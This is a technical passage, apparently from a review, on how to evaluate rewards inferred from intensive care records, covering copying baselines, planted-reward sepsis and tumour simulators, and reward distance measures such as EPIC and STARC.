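A rule that repeats the last ventilator setting could score as well as the inferred reward. If the ventilator goes on once and off once during an average test admission of 7.4 days, the rule is right on 1,063 of 1,065 steps, or 99.8%. The inferred policy's 0.3% error rate is about three wrong steps per admission, roughly what the copying rule would get wrong if some patients went on and off more than once. The policy could learn to copy because the current ventilator setting is part of the state. This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues did not test the copying rule. Riachi and colleagues also call the high ventilator match unsurprising.

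Figures from a larger database support the same conclusion. *FIRST-ICU* (Aikodon, Olier and colleagues, 2026) predicted seven intensive care treatments from 23,926 MIMIC-IV admissions without inferring any reward. Invasive ventilation started in 0.4% of its four-hour windows and stopped in 1.2%. Always predicting "no change" would therefore be right in 98.4% of windows, and ten-minute steps leave much less time for a change.

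The propofol policy can't copy the current dose because the state doesn't include it, which may be why its match rate is so much lower. Repeating the last dose would probably score well above 54%, since staff are unlikely to change an infusion every ten minutes. The inferred weights, the equal weights and one random weighting all score about 54%, which is also suspicious. Policies that almost always chose the most common dose level would produce such similar scores, but Yu and colleagues don't report how common each level was.

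### What the test did rule out

Held-out prediction did rule out the three random weightings. Choosing among the eight actions at random would match 12.5% of joint decisions and half of the ventilator decisions, so all three weightings did worse than chance on the ventilator. The seven weights therefore affect behaviour, and some values of the weights are incompatible with the records, at least given the rest of the model.

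It is less clear which weights the data constrain. The first random weighting is closer to equal weights than the inferred one is (the differences across the seven weights add up to 0.30, compared with 0.58), yet it matches under half of the ventilator decisions. C4 is larger than C6 in all three random weightings, but not in the two successful ones, equal and inferred. The ventilator decisions may have constrained the balance between C4 and C6, but five weightings are too few to be sure.

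Some studies do not even test their policies against held-out decisions. In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) inferred a reward for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and reported that their policy earned more of that reward as training went on, which shows that the optimiser worked. They also found that the policy did better on a standard score for clotting time, which is evidence that the reward is related to good dosing. But they did not check whether the policy predicted held-out doses, so a reward that no clinician was following could have passed both tests.

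Policies that agree closely with clinicians on average can still differ greatly from each other. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes two dosing policies that both agreed closely with recorded doses, partly because their training rewarded imitation. Patients whose doses were closer to one policy died less often, and patients whose doses were closer to the other died more often. These correlations show that the policies differ, but not which is better, because the sickest patients may need different doses.

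### Harder tests of prediction

The simplest improvement is to report the copying rule's accuracy next to the model's. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) does this for a daily questionnaire about infection and organ failure that doctors fill in at a Mannheim intensive care unit. The task is to predict recorded assessments, not treatments, and the doctors can see their previous answers, which probably encourages repetition. Copying the previous day's answers was right 96.2% of the time, but never when an answer changed. A neural network predicted 20.7% of the changed answers correctly but scored only 93.4% overall. One large forecasting model, fine-tuned on the data, made the same prediction as copying on all but 2 of 281,952 answers.

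They give an exact formula for the trade-off. If *r* is the share of answers that change, then

*accuracy − copying accuracy = r × (share of changes predicted correctly) − (1 − r) × (share of unchanged answers predicted to change)*

If ventilator settings change on 0.2% of steps, a policy that predicted every change would be only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than one that copied the previous setting. It would lose that gain if it also wrongly predicted a change on 0.2% of the other steps. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for comparing ventilator policies at ten-minute steps.

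Researchers can instead score the changes separately. Riachi and colleagues ask for precision (the share of predicted events that happened) and recall (the share of actual events that the model predicted). Aikodon and colleagues sort each window into starting, stopping, staying on or staying off a treatment, and give the four equal weight in the average, so the rare starts count as much as the long stretches without change. They also tested starts in patients with no earlier treatment to copy. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model, ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 across treatments, which is much better evidence that a model has learned from the patient's condition. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies a related idea during training by giving more weight to decisions that sharply separate expert from non-expert care.

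Step length also affects the score. Sun and Tang (2025) trained sepsis policies with 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. To compare the policies fairly, they had to convert each one's doses to the other step sizes, for example by repeating a four-hour dose over four one-hour steps. A similar conversion would show how much of the 99.7% remains when a ventilator policy has to predict hours ahead.

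Behaviour cloning is a more demanding baseline than copying. A clone trained on the same 13 features would show how predictable propofol doses are when the current dose is unknown, and so whether 54% is nearly the best possible score or a poor one. If the inferred reward predicts doses about as well as the clone, assuming that clinicians maximise that reward loses little accuracy. If it does much worse, the form of the reward, the transition model or the choice rule is probably wrong. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, compares its policy with cloning, random doses and a policy based on nutrition guidelines. The random policy is only a lower bound, much like Yu and colleagues' random weightings.

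The behavior clone has to be a good one. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, found that a decision tree for arthritis treatment consisted largely of rules about continuing the previous drug. They replaced it with separate trees for the first treatment, for whether the patient switches, and for the new drug. This raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 94.9%. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case in which clinicians gave a treatment above one in which they did not. The same change made no difference in sepsis, where clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously.

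Action matching also doesn't measure how confident a model is. On the two-state ward, clinicians give the drug in 90% of low-pressure hours. A model that gives the drug a 90% probability in those hours gets the same match rate as one that gives it 51%, because the drug is the more likely action under both. But over 100 such hours, the clinicians' decisions are more than a quadrillion times as likely under the 90% model. A Boltzmann method already produces these probabilities, so reporting them on held-out patients takes almost no extra work. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports the match rate together with the probability that its policy gives to the clinician's action. It treats a low probability as a sign that the clinician's action was poor, whereas for an inferred reward, a low probability would be evidence against the reward.

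The probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that clinicians give a treatment in about 70% of the cases where the model predicts 70%. Matsson and colleagues report calibration error for their clones, and Sun and Tang considered calibration when choosing theirs. Aikodon and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, below 0.035. Scores this low can be easy to reach for rarely used drugs. If a drug is in use 1% of the time, always predicting 1% scores about 0.01.

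All of these scores depend on the test patients being absent from the training data. Fracarolli and Riezler found that splitting their data by hospital stay, as earlier work had done, put 24 patients in both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues split their data by admission, so a patient with two admissions could have ended up in both sets.

Predicting decisions at a different hospital is a harder test. Aikodon and colleagues trained a model on Boston patients and tested it on 12,603 admissions in Amsterdam, where prescribing is very different. Phenylephrine, a vasopressor, was used in 37% of admissions in Boston and 0.2% in Amsterdam, while dopamine was used in 4% in Boston and 27% in Amsterdam. The model's AUROC stayed above 0.90 for broader categories of treatment.

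A change in guidelines allows a similar test over time. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, assembled sepsis records from Boston's MIMIC-IV and a 12-hospital network partly for this purpose. They report only how well behaviour cloning predicts treatment (AUROC 0.83) and leave inverse reinforcement learning and the comparisons between groups to future work.

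Testing at a new hospital can also show whether an inferred reward predicts decisions better than behaviour cloning. A clone trained in Boston can only apply Boston clinicians' habits to Amsterdam patients. With a reward, researchers can estimate a new transition model from Amsterdam patients and work out what a clinician with the same goals would do there. If this predicted Amsterdam clinicians' decisions better than the clone did, it would be evidence that the reward had captured something about goals. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the reward could be wrong or Amsterdam clinicians could have different goals.

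## A sepsis simulator: recovering a reward planted in advance

A prediction test on hospital records can rule out a reward but can't confirm one. Researchers who simulate the patients can get around this by choosing the reward themselves, which is called planting it. They compute the best policy for the planted reward and record how that policy treats simulated patients. Then they run an inverse reinforcement learning method on the records, without giving it the planted reward, and score the reward it infers against the planted one.

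*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tests its method on simulated sepsis before applying it to hospital records of low blood pressure. A method that can't recover a known goal from simple simulated patients with complete records is unlikely to work on real ones. Success is weaker evidence, because the simulated clinicians decide exactly as the researchers programmed them to, and real clinicians may decide differently.

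### The patients and the two planted rewards

Oberst and Sontag presented the simulator in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Chang and colleagues call it a coarse physiological model. Each patient has a heart rate, systolic blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, recorded in broad categories such as low, normal and high. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), which uses the same simulator, lists the treatments as antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Each is on or off, so there are eight combinations. The four measurements have 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90 possible combinations. Multiplying by two for whether the patient has diabetes and by eight for the current treatments gives 1,440 states. A stay lasts at most 20 steps.

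The simulator has so few states, and its transition probabilities are known, so Chang and colleagues could compute the best policy exactly by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the equation for *Q* until the values stop changing. They used that policy to generate 5,000 trajectories for training and testing. They also added a feature of random noise to make the problem harder.

They planted two different rewards, both of which depend on the patient's measurements after the treatment:

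| Next measurement | Curved reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (low, normal, high) | −0.8, 0, −1 | −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 |
| Systolic pressure (low, normal, high) | −1.2, 0, −0.6 | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 |
| Oxygen (low, normal) | −1, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Glucose (five levels, lowest to highest) | −0.8, −0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |

The curved reward is roughly what a clinician might want, with 0 for a patient who is normal in every respect and a penalty for each abnormality. The linear reward is highest for a patient with a slow heart rate, low blood pressure and very high glucose. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards may not be clinically meaningful, but the rewards can still be used to test a method, because a good method should recover whatever reward the researchers planted.

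### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues built on a method from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It grew out of an assumption much like Boltzmann choice, but about whole courses of treatment: the probability of a course is proportional to exp(total reward). Turning that into an actual probability means dividing by a sum over every possible course. Eight treatment combinations over 20 steps make about 10¹⁸ treatment sequences, before anyone counts the ways patients might respond. There are shortcuts in small environments, but in large ones researchers have to estimate the sum. The survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces how later work recast the problem as a contest between two models:

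1. A policy, called the generator, chooses treatments for simulated patients.
2. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to separate the generator's steps from the expert's.
3. The generator earns more for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and its policy changes accordingly.
4. The second and third steps repeat until the discriminator does no better than chance.

The reward comes out of this because of the particular form of the discriminator. Its estimate that a step is the expert's is

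*D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))*

where *π(a|s)* is the generator's own probability of choosing that treatment, and *f* is the only part the discriminator has to learn.

On the two-state ward, clinicians give the drug in 90% of low-pressure hours. Suppose the generator gives it in 50%, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of steps from each. The chance that a "give" came from the clinicians is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, and for a "wait" it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The formula produces those figures when *f* is log 0.9 for giving and log 0.1 for waiting. The generator's reward is *f* − log *π*, or 0.59 for giving and −1.61 for waiting, so it gives the drug more often. Once it reaches 90%, both rewards are zero and the discriminator assigns each step a 50% chance of having come from the clinicians.

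Like the log-probability reward of van der Laan and colleagues, this *f* holds nothing that behaviour cloning couldn't have supplied. The method therefore splits it into two parts:

*f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)*

The terms in *h* are a learned potential shaping, meant to absorb differences in value between states. That leaves *g* as the inferred reward, which equals the true reward plus a constant under the method's assumptions. Fu and colleagues report that their recovered rewards still worked after the environment's dynamics changed.

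In the sepsis simulation, Chang and colleagues recomputed the generator's policy by value iteration after every 20 discriminator updates, using the simulator's own transition probabilities. A badly trained policy or a wrong transition model therefore can't explain the errors they found.

### Rewards on the next state, drawn as curves

Chang and colleagues made two changes to the method. First, *g* depends on the patient's next state instead of the current one. They reason that doctors give a vasopressor for the blood pressure they expect it to produce over the next few hours. With hospital data, this change requires a second model that predicts the next state under each possible treatment, which is why the title includes "what-if".

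The change has little effect on what the reward can express. A reward *r* on the next state and a reward *r*/γ on the current state differ only by potential shaping, apart from a small remainder at the end of a stay. Either version could therefore represent the planted goals, so any difference between their results must come mainly from how well training goes.

The second change matters more. Many earlier methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, assume a linear reward, with one weight per measurement. Normal blood pressure then always scores halfway between low and high, so it can never score higher than both. The planted glucose curve rises and falls symmetrically, so the straight line that fits it best may well be flat, as if glucose didn't matter.

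Chang and colleagues replaced the line with a generalized additive model:

*g = f₁(heart rate) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(oxygen) + f₄(glucose)*

Each *f* can be a curve of any shape, and a clinician can look at the four graphs one at a time to see what the model rewards. But the measurements can't interact, so low blood pressure has the same penalty whatever the heart rate is. The curves were fitted with NodeGAM, a generalized additive model built from soft decision trees, because the adversarial training requires a model that can be adjusted in small gradient steps.

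### Near-expert results from wrong rewards

The table gives the total planted reward that each inferred reward's policy earned, with the distance between the inferred and planted rewards in brackets. Returns are not comparable across discount factors.

| Inferred reward | Curved, γ = 0.9 | Curved, γ = 0.5 | Linear, γ = 0.9 | Linear, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, next state | −0.894 (0.282) | −0.357 (0.345) | 1.682 (0.073) | 0.344 (0.195) |
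| Additive, current state | −0.931 (0.358) | −0.357 (0.421) | 1.670 (0.210) | 0.342 (0.234) |
| Linear, next state | −6.449 (0.471) | −1.003 (0.547) | 1.698 (0.016) | 0.343 (0.343) |
| Linear, current state | not reported | not reported | 1.690 (0.051) | 0.343 (0.358) |
| Expert | −0.883 (0) | −0.356 (0) | 1.708 (0) | 0.345 (0) |

The test clearly caught the error of fitting a linear model to a curved reward. When the planted reward was curved and the discount factor was 0.9, the linear model lost about seven times as much reward as the expert. Abbeel and Ng's method (−6.112) and the linear method from *Learning "What-if" Explanations* (−7.637) did about as badly. The additive model on next states earned −0.894 against the expert's −0.883, a gap smaller than its reported uncertainty of 0.013. An ordinary neural network, which has no readable curves, did no better than the additive model.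 However, the additive model had an advantage because the planted reward was itself a sum of curves.

The additive model's reward was still at a distance of 0.282 from the truth. Chang and colleagues don't report the distance for a reward of zero everywhere, but it is probably close to the linear model's 0.471, because that model's graphs were flat in this setting. Against that rough baseline, the additive model removed about 40% of the error, and its policy was almost indistinguishable from the expert's. Its graphs had the right general shapes, and it was the only model to find that mid-range glucose is best, so most of the remaining error is probably in the heights of the curves.

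The clearest case is the linear model on next states when the planted reward was also linear. At a discount factor of 0.9, the model recovered the reward almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.016 from the planted reward. At 0.5, the distance was 0.343, about twenty times as large. Its policy fell short of the expert by 0.6% at both discount factors.

At the lower discount factor, both linear models inferred a reward that fell as glucose rose, although the planted reward increased with glucose. They made this error despite having the right form, thousands of trajectories and the correct transition probabilities. The policies from all four methods that report a distance scored between 0.342 and 0.344, against 0.345 for the expert, while the distances ranged from 0.195 to 0.358. Someone who concluded from the linear weights that these experts wanted lower glucose would have been wrong, and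 the policy's near-expert performance would not have revealed the error.

Chang and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it isn't very surprising. None of the three treatments is mainly for glucose, so the glucose weight may have little influence on the decisions and therefore be hard to infer from them. Over a 20-step stay, a discount factor of 0.5 also puts half of the total discount weight on the first step, compared with 11% at 0.9, so slow effects of treatment hardly count.

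The simulated experts also never made a mistake, and flawless decisions reveal little about the sizes of rewards, as the two-state ward showed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who are still learning. A researcher who knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero can be sure of recovering at most the best action. But if the learner makes Boltzmann errors around estimates that converge on the truth, the researcher can recover the reward values up to a constant. Recovering the sizes of rewards may therefore be harder in a planted test with flawless experts than in a hospital.

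*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how a wrong reward can produce a good policy. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the policy goes to A and looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice.

Gleave and colleagues also found a failure specific to adversarial methods, in a task where a point has to travel around a wall to a goal. The generators from two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the two inferred rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently adequate only along the paths that the generators already took. This is a reason not to take for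 granted the robustness that Fu and colleagues report. Chang and colleagues' exact planning offers some protection, because value iteration considers every state, not only those on the generator's usual path.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

A useful distance between two rewards has to remove scale and potential shaping before comparing them. Subtracting one reward from the other, entry by entry, removes neither. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out two problems with scale. Multiplying every entry by a thousand changes no decision but makes the difference enormous, and a reward with tiny entries is very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Potential shaping causes the same trouble, as the two-state ward example showed with a reward that penalised recovery.

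Chang and colleagues deal with scale directly. They shift each inferred reward so that its average is zero, then multiply it by whichever number *a* brings it closest to the planted one:

*minimise over a: Σ |planted curve − a × inferred curve| × count*

The sum runs over every level of every measurement, and the count is how often that level occurs in the expert's records. The number *a* ought to be positive, though the printed formula doesn't require it. A negative *a* would flip the sign of a completely reversed reward and give it a perfect score. The rule doesn't account for shaping, which the *h* term handles. It also gives almost no weight to levels the expert's patients rarely reach.

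EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, removes both. It first replaces each entry with

*R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]*

where the capital letters are states and treatments drawn at random. The first average is about what one can expect after arriving in *s′*, and the second is about what one can expect in *s*, so any shaping attached to those two states cancels. The last term removes a constant.

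On the two-state ward, with every state and treatment equally likely in the averages, the entries for an hour of waiting become:

| Waiting | True reward | Shaped reward | Both, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to normal | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Low to low | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Normal to normal | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Normal to low | 0 | 1.8 | −0.4 |

For example, including the drug penalty, the shaped reward averages −0.7 over transitions that start at low pressure, 1.3 over those that start at normal pressure, and 0.3 overall. The corrected entry for recovery is −1 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the true reward's corrected entry.

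EPIC then computes the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The true and shaped rewards are therefore at distance 0, although three of their four entries in the table differ. A distance that can be 0 between different rewards is called a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes pseudometrics as ideal for identifying equivalent rewards with different numerical values.

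Suppose a method returns a drug penalty of 1 instead of 0.2. The inferred reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the true reward and an EPIC distance of 0.29 from it. On the original ward, the resulting policy still treats at low pressure and waits at normal pressure, so it earns as much as the expert's. At the hospital where the drug works only 45% of the time, the policy waits at low pressure instead of treating, which lowers the return for a patient who starts with low pressure by 0.40. On the original ward, the error shows up in the EPIC distance but not in the policy's performance.

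Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from following the wrong reward's best policy, even in a new environment. The limit is loose. For the drug penalty of 1, a limit that holds for any transition probabilities in the ward would allow a loss of about 240, although no policy there can earn more than 10.

The result also depends on which transitions are compared. A reward built to show this was correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gave more reward than the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 along an expert's path, but 0.397 when some random wandering was mixed in, and a policy trained on it failed badly. The rule in the sepsis simulation has the same weakness, because it counts only the states in the expert's records.

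### Distances that use the transition model

EPIC averages over next states whether or not a patient could reach them in one step. A learned reward may be nearly arbitrary for impossible transitions, since its training data contained none. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) introduced DARD, which averages only over next states that a transition model allows, so someone has to supply that model.

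STARC is a family of distances that also ignore S′-redistribution, the moving of reward among next states. One version first calculates what a reference policy would earn from each state. It then replaces each reward entry with how much more or less than that baseline a treatment would earn if the reference policy were followed afterward. It puts both rewards on a common scale before subtracting them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. EPIC lacks the second guarantee, and they argue that its version of the first covers the wrong kind of loss.

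They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. The results were less precise in a simulated robot arm with continuous states, where they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was 0.90 instead of 0, and the distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71. Such estimates can rank several inferred rewards, but a single one would be hard to interpret.

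A STARC distance is specific to one environment, because redistributed rewards stop being equivalent when the transitions change. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suggest using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used. EPIC is the more cautious choice when that environment is unknown.

### Comparing rankings instead of rewards

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), measures how closely a reward's ranking of complete trajectories matches a person's. If *P* is the number of trajectory pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties the coefficient is (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*), which runs from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the full formula, which has a larger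 denominator when there are ties.

In Gleave and colleagues' example, with one trajectory ending in each state, the user ranks the trajectories A, B, C, while ranking them by reward gives A, C, B. The two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, even though the policy that goes to A is perfect.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use the coefficient to score recovery of planted rewards in three simulators, one of which models insulin dosing. They preferred it to policy performance because training policies for these long tasks takes a lot of computation, and because it covers all the trajectories, not only the best ones. For a planted reward that put patients' health risks first, the reward a language model wrote from a realistic description scored 0.27 (standard error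 0.29). Their own method, which learned from a language model's preferences between imagined trajectories, scored 0.85. They compare only trajectories with the same starting state, which is sensible because shaping changes the total reward by an amount that depends on that state.

These scores differ in what a researcher must have in order to compute them:

| Score | Needs a known reward? | What else it needs |
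|---|---|---|
| Return under the planted reward | Yes | A simulator to run the policy in |
| Chang and colleagues' rescaled distance | Yes | The expert's state counts |
| EPIC | Only to measure error | A choice of transitions to compare |
| DARD, STARC | Only to measure error | Transition probabilities, or samples from them |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | No | Someone's ranking of trajectories |

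EPIC, DARD and STARC need a known reward only to measure error. They can compare any two rewards, including two that different methods inferred from the same hospital records. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping inferred rewards by these distances and argue that a larger group is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached similar answers. This argument is reasonable if the methods make different assumptions, but if they all estimate the risk of bleeding from patient outcomes, they will all infer the same exaggerated aversion to bleeding.

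The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient avoids this by using new information. Researchers could show intensivists pairs of real patients who started alike, ask which course of illness and treatment was better, and compare the answers with the inferred reward. But the intensivists would judge with hindsight and might prefer courses they would not have aimed for at the bedside.

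## Tumour treatment and record-based simulators: making planted tests harder

Chang and colleagues gave their method the simulator's transition probabilities, so it did not have to learn how patients respond to treatment. The method in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Jarrett and colleagues, 2020) learns these responses from the records, as it would have to in a hospital. The paper's simulated clinicians also take into account a patient's history as well as the latest measurements.

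Each simulated patient has a tumour and some side effects, and at each of up to 20 steps the clinician treats or waits. The next tumour volume is the average of the last five volumes, plus 2.5, minus 2.5 for every treatment in those five steps, plus a little noise. One treatment in every five steps therefore holds the tumour steady. Treatment also adds to the side effects. (The printed formula subtracts a constant so large that side effects would fall even under continuous treatment. This contradicts the text and is probably a misprint.)

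### Matching the clinicians' totals

The reward weighs what the clinician can expect at the next step:

*R(h,a) = w₁ × (predicted tumour volume) + w₂ × (predicted side effects)*

Here *h* is the history of measurements and treatments, and both predictions assume that the clinician takes action *a*. Each prediction is divided by its upper limit, 50 for tumour volume and 15 for side effects. A clinician who wants both to be low has two negative weights, and the outcome whose weight is larger in magnitude matters more to them.

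In a hypothetical case, treatment would bring a patient's tumour to 20 and side effects to 6, while waiting would leave them at 25 and 3. With weights of −0.3 on the tumour and −0.7 on side effects, treating scores −0.40 and waiting −0.29, so waiting is the better next step. With the weights swapped, treating scores −0.40 and waiting −0.41, so treating is slightly better.

To find the weights, the method follows Abbeel and Ng and compares policies by their feature expectations, which here are the expected discounted sums of predicted tumour volumes and predicted side effects. A policy's long-run reward is *w₁* times one sum plus *w₂* times the other, so a policy with the same sums as the clinicians' has the same long-run reward as theirs, whatever their weights are.

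Suppose the clinicians' sums are 6 for tumour volume and 2 for side effects, and a first candidate policy has sums of 4 and 4. The new weights are the clinicians' sums minus the candidate's, or 2 and −2, which reward large tumours. The best policy under those weights overshoots, with sums of 9 and 1. The method then finds the point between (4, 4) and (9, 1) that is closest to the clinicians' sums, which is (6.35, 2.59), and subtracts it from the clinicians' sums. After rescaling, the weights are −0.375 and −0.625. The method repeats this process for up to 50 rounds and returns the weights whose policy came closest to the clinicians' sums. Matching the sums does not guarantee the right weights, and Bica and colleagues rely on experiments to show that weights that match the sums are also the right ones.

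The clinicians' sums come from the records, but a candidate policy's sums have to be estimated because nobody can try the policy on patients. Bica and colleagues therefore train a counterfactual recurrent network, which predicts what would happen after either action. Doctors treat patients whose tumours have been growing, and if those patients are also prone to side effects, an ordinary predictive model can make the treatment look more harmful than it is. The network counters this bias by summarising each patient's history in a way that does not reveal which treatment followed. This correction works only if the records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

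### What the simulation showed

Bica and colleagues generated 10,000 courses of treatment for each combination of planted weights and discount factor. They examined the recovered weights in one case, with planted weights of −0.3 and −0.7 and a discount factor of 0.99:

| Method | Total planted reward | Expert actions matched | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual network, history | −2.89 | 81.8% | Closest to the planted weights |
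| Ordinary network, history | −3.23 | 77.8% | Right trade-off, but much more variable |
| Ordinary network, current measurements | −3.78 | 62.5% | Wrong |
| Successor features, history | −3.31 | 76.3% | None that a person can read |
| Successor features, current measurements | −3.56 | 75.4% | None that a person can read |
| Simulated expert | −2.72 | | |

The successor-feature methods come from earlier work by Lee and colleagues. The rewards in these methods are weights on the hidden layers of a neural network. Bica and colleagues plot the weights that the other three methods recovered over ten runs but do not give the numerical values, so the size of the remaining error is unclear.

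It is also unclear how accurately the method would recover the weights in other cases. In this case, its policy fell 6% short of the expert, the second-smallest shortfall across the six combinations of weights and discount factor, which ranged from 5% to 23%. The match rates are also hard to judge. The simulated expert chose partly at random, so no policy could match every action, and Bica and colleagues do not give the highest possible match rate.

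The most informative failure is the network that used only the latest tumour volume and side effects, even though the patient's response depended on five steps of history. It inferred the clinicians' priorities incorrectly. Its match rate was also by far the lowest, so in this case action matching would have given a warning.

### Antibiotics in real records

Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who had received antibiotics in intensive care. It gave the largest weight to lowering temperature and the next largest to white blood cell count. Its policy matched 83.4% of the recorded decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the other methods.

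They could check the match rate and whether the weights made clinical sense. They ran the simulation because they could not check the weights against the truth. They also could not check how patients would have fared under the treatment they did not get, or whether the records contained everything that influenced the doctors.

Fever and a raised white cell count are standard signs of infection, so the ranking is plausible. But it would also be plausible if the method had only identified what prompts doctors to prescribe. A doctor who gives antibiotics to a feverish patient mostly wants to treat the infection, and the fever is a sign of it. Bica and colleagues themselves explain the prescriptions by the risk of leaving a serious infection untreated. Their reward has no term for that risk, so the aim could only appear as a preference about temperature and the other measurements.

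The match rate has the same weakness here as in the ventilator study. A patient's history includes earlier treatments, and a course of antibiotics usually lasts for days, so some of the 83.4% may come from repeating the previous decision. The comparison does not include a copying rule or a behaviour clone.

Bica and colleagues say they are describing how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors compute anything like this reward. That is a reasonable defence of a linear formula, but it also gives up the claim that the reward is faithful to doctors' actual goals, because a formula can describe behaviour accurately even if nobody was pursuing the goals in it.

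### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Both planted tests were easy in four ways. The planted rewards had a form that at least one of the tested methods assumed. The simulated clinicians were optimal, or chose with probabilities based on nearly optimal values. The records included everything the clinicians acted on. The transition model was also good, because Chang and colleagues supplied the true one and Bica and colleagues could learn theirs from thousands of complete histories.

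A harder test would break these assumptions separately. The two-state ward shows what could happen. As before, the true drug penalty is 0.2, α is 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The method knows the real transition probabilities and infers one drug penalty for low pressure and another for normal pressure. Each row changes one thing:

| Change | Drug given, low | Drug given, normal | Inferred penalty, low | Inferred penalty, normal |
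|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True penalty is 0.5 at low pressure | 82% | 35% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clinicians believe the drug restores low pressure 60% of the time, not 80% | 81% | 36% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Half of the clinicians have a penalty of 1 | 73% | 17% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| In 10% of low-pressure hours, clinicians see an unrecorded reason to withhold the drug | 82% | 34% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

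The method reproduces both drug rates exactly in every row, so testing it on held-out decisions from the same ward would not reveal a problem. In each altered case, it infers that clinicians dislike the drug more when pressure is low. This is true only when the penalty really is 0.5 at low pressure, because no clinician on the ward has that preference in the cases with the mistaken belief, the mixed group or the hidden reason.

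A simpler method that allowed only one penalty for both states could not match both rates in any of the altered cases, and the poor fit would be a warning. A poor fit is also what results when the planted reward has a form the method can't express, as in Chang and colleagues' test of a linear model on a curved reward. Making the reward more flexible fixes the problem if the form was wrong, but hides it if something else was.

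As with the misjudged bleeding risk, new evidence would expose a mistaken belief. Once convinced that the drug works 80% of the time, these clinicians would give it in 90% of low-pressure hours, while the inferred reward would still predict 81%. Jarrett and colleagues account for this by inferring the clinician's beliefs about how patients respond separately. A planted test of such a method should include some clinicians with a mistaken belief and others with a higher penalty, and check whether the method can tell them apart.

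*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests a related error outside medicine. The simulated demonstrator is still learning which of several options is best, and the method that infers its values assumes the wrong starting beliefs. The errors are largest at first and generally shrink as the demonstrator gains experience. If the same holds in medicine, a wrong assumption about clinicians' beliefs would cause the largest errors when they are new to a drug.

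With a mixed group of clinicians, the inferred penalty of 0.69 describes neither half. If the records identified the clinician, this failure would be visible because the model would predict too few drugs for one half and too many for the other. A planted test can also measure the distance from each half's reward separately, since a reward halfway between two opposed ones could look acceptable on average.

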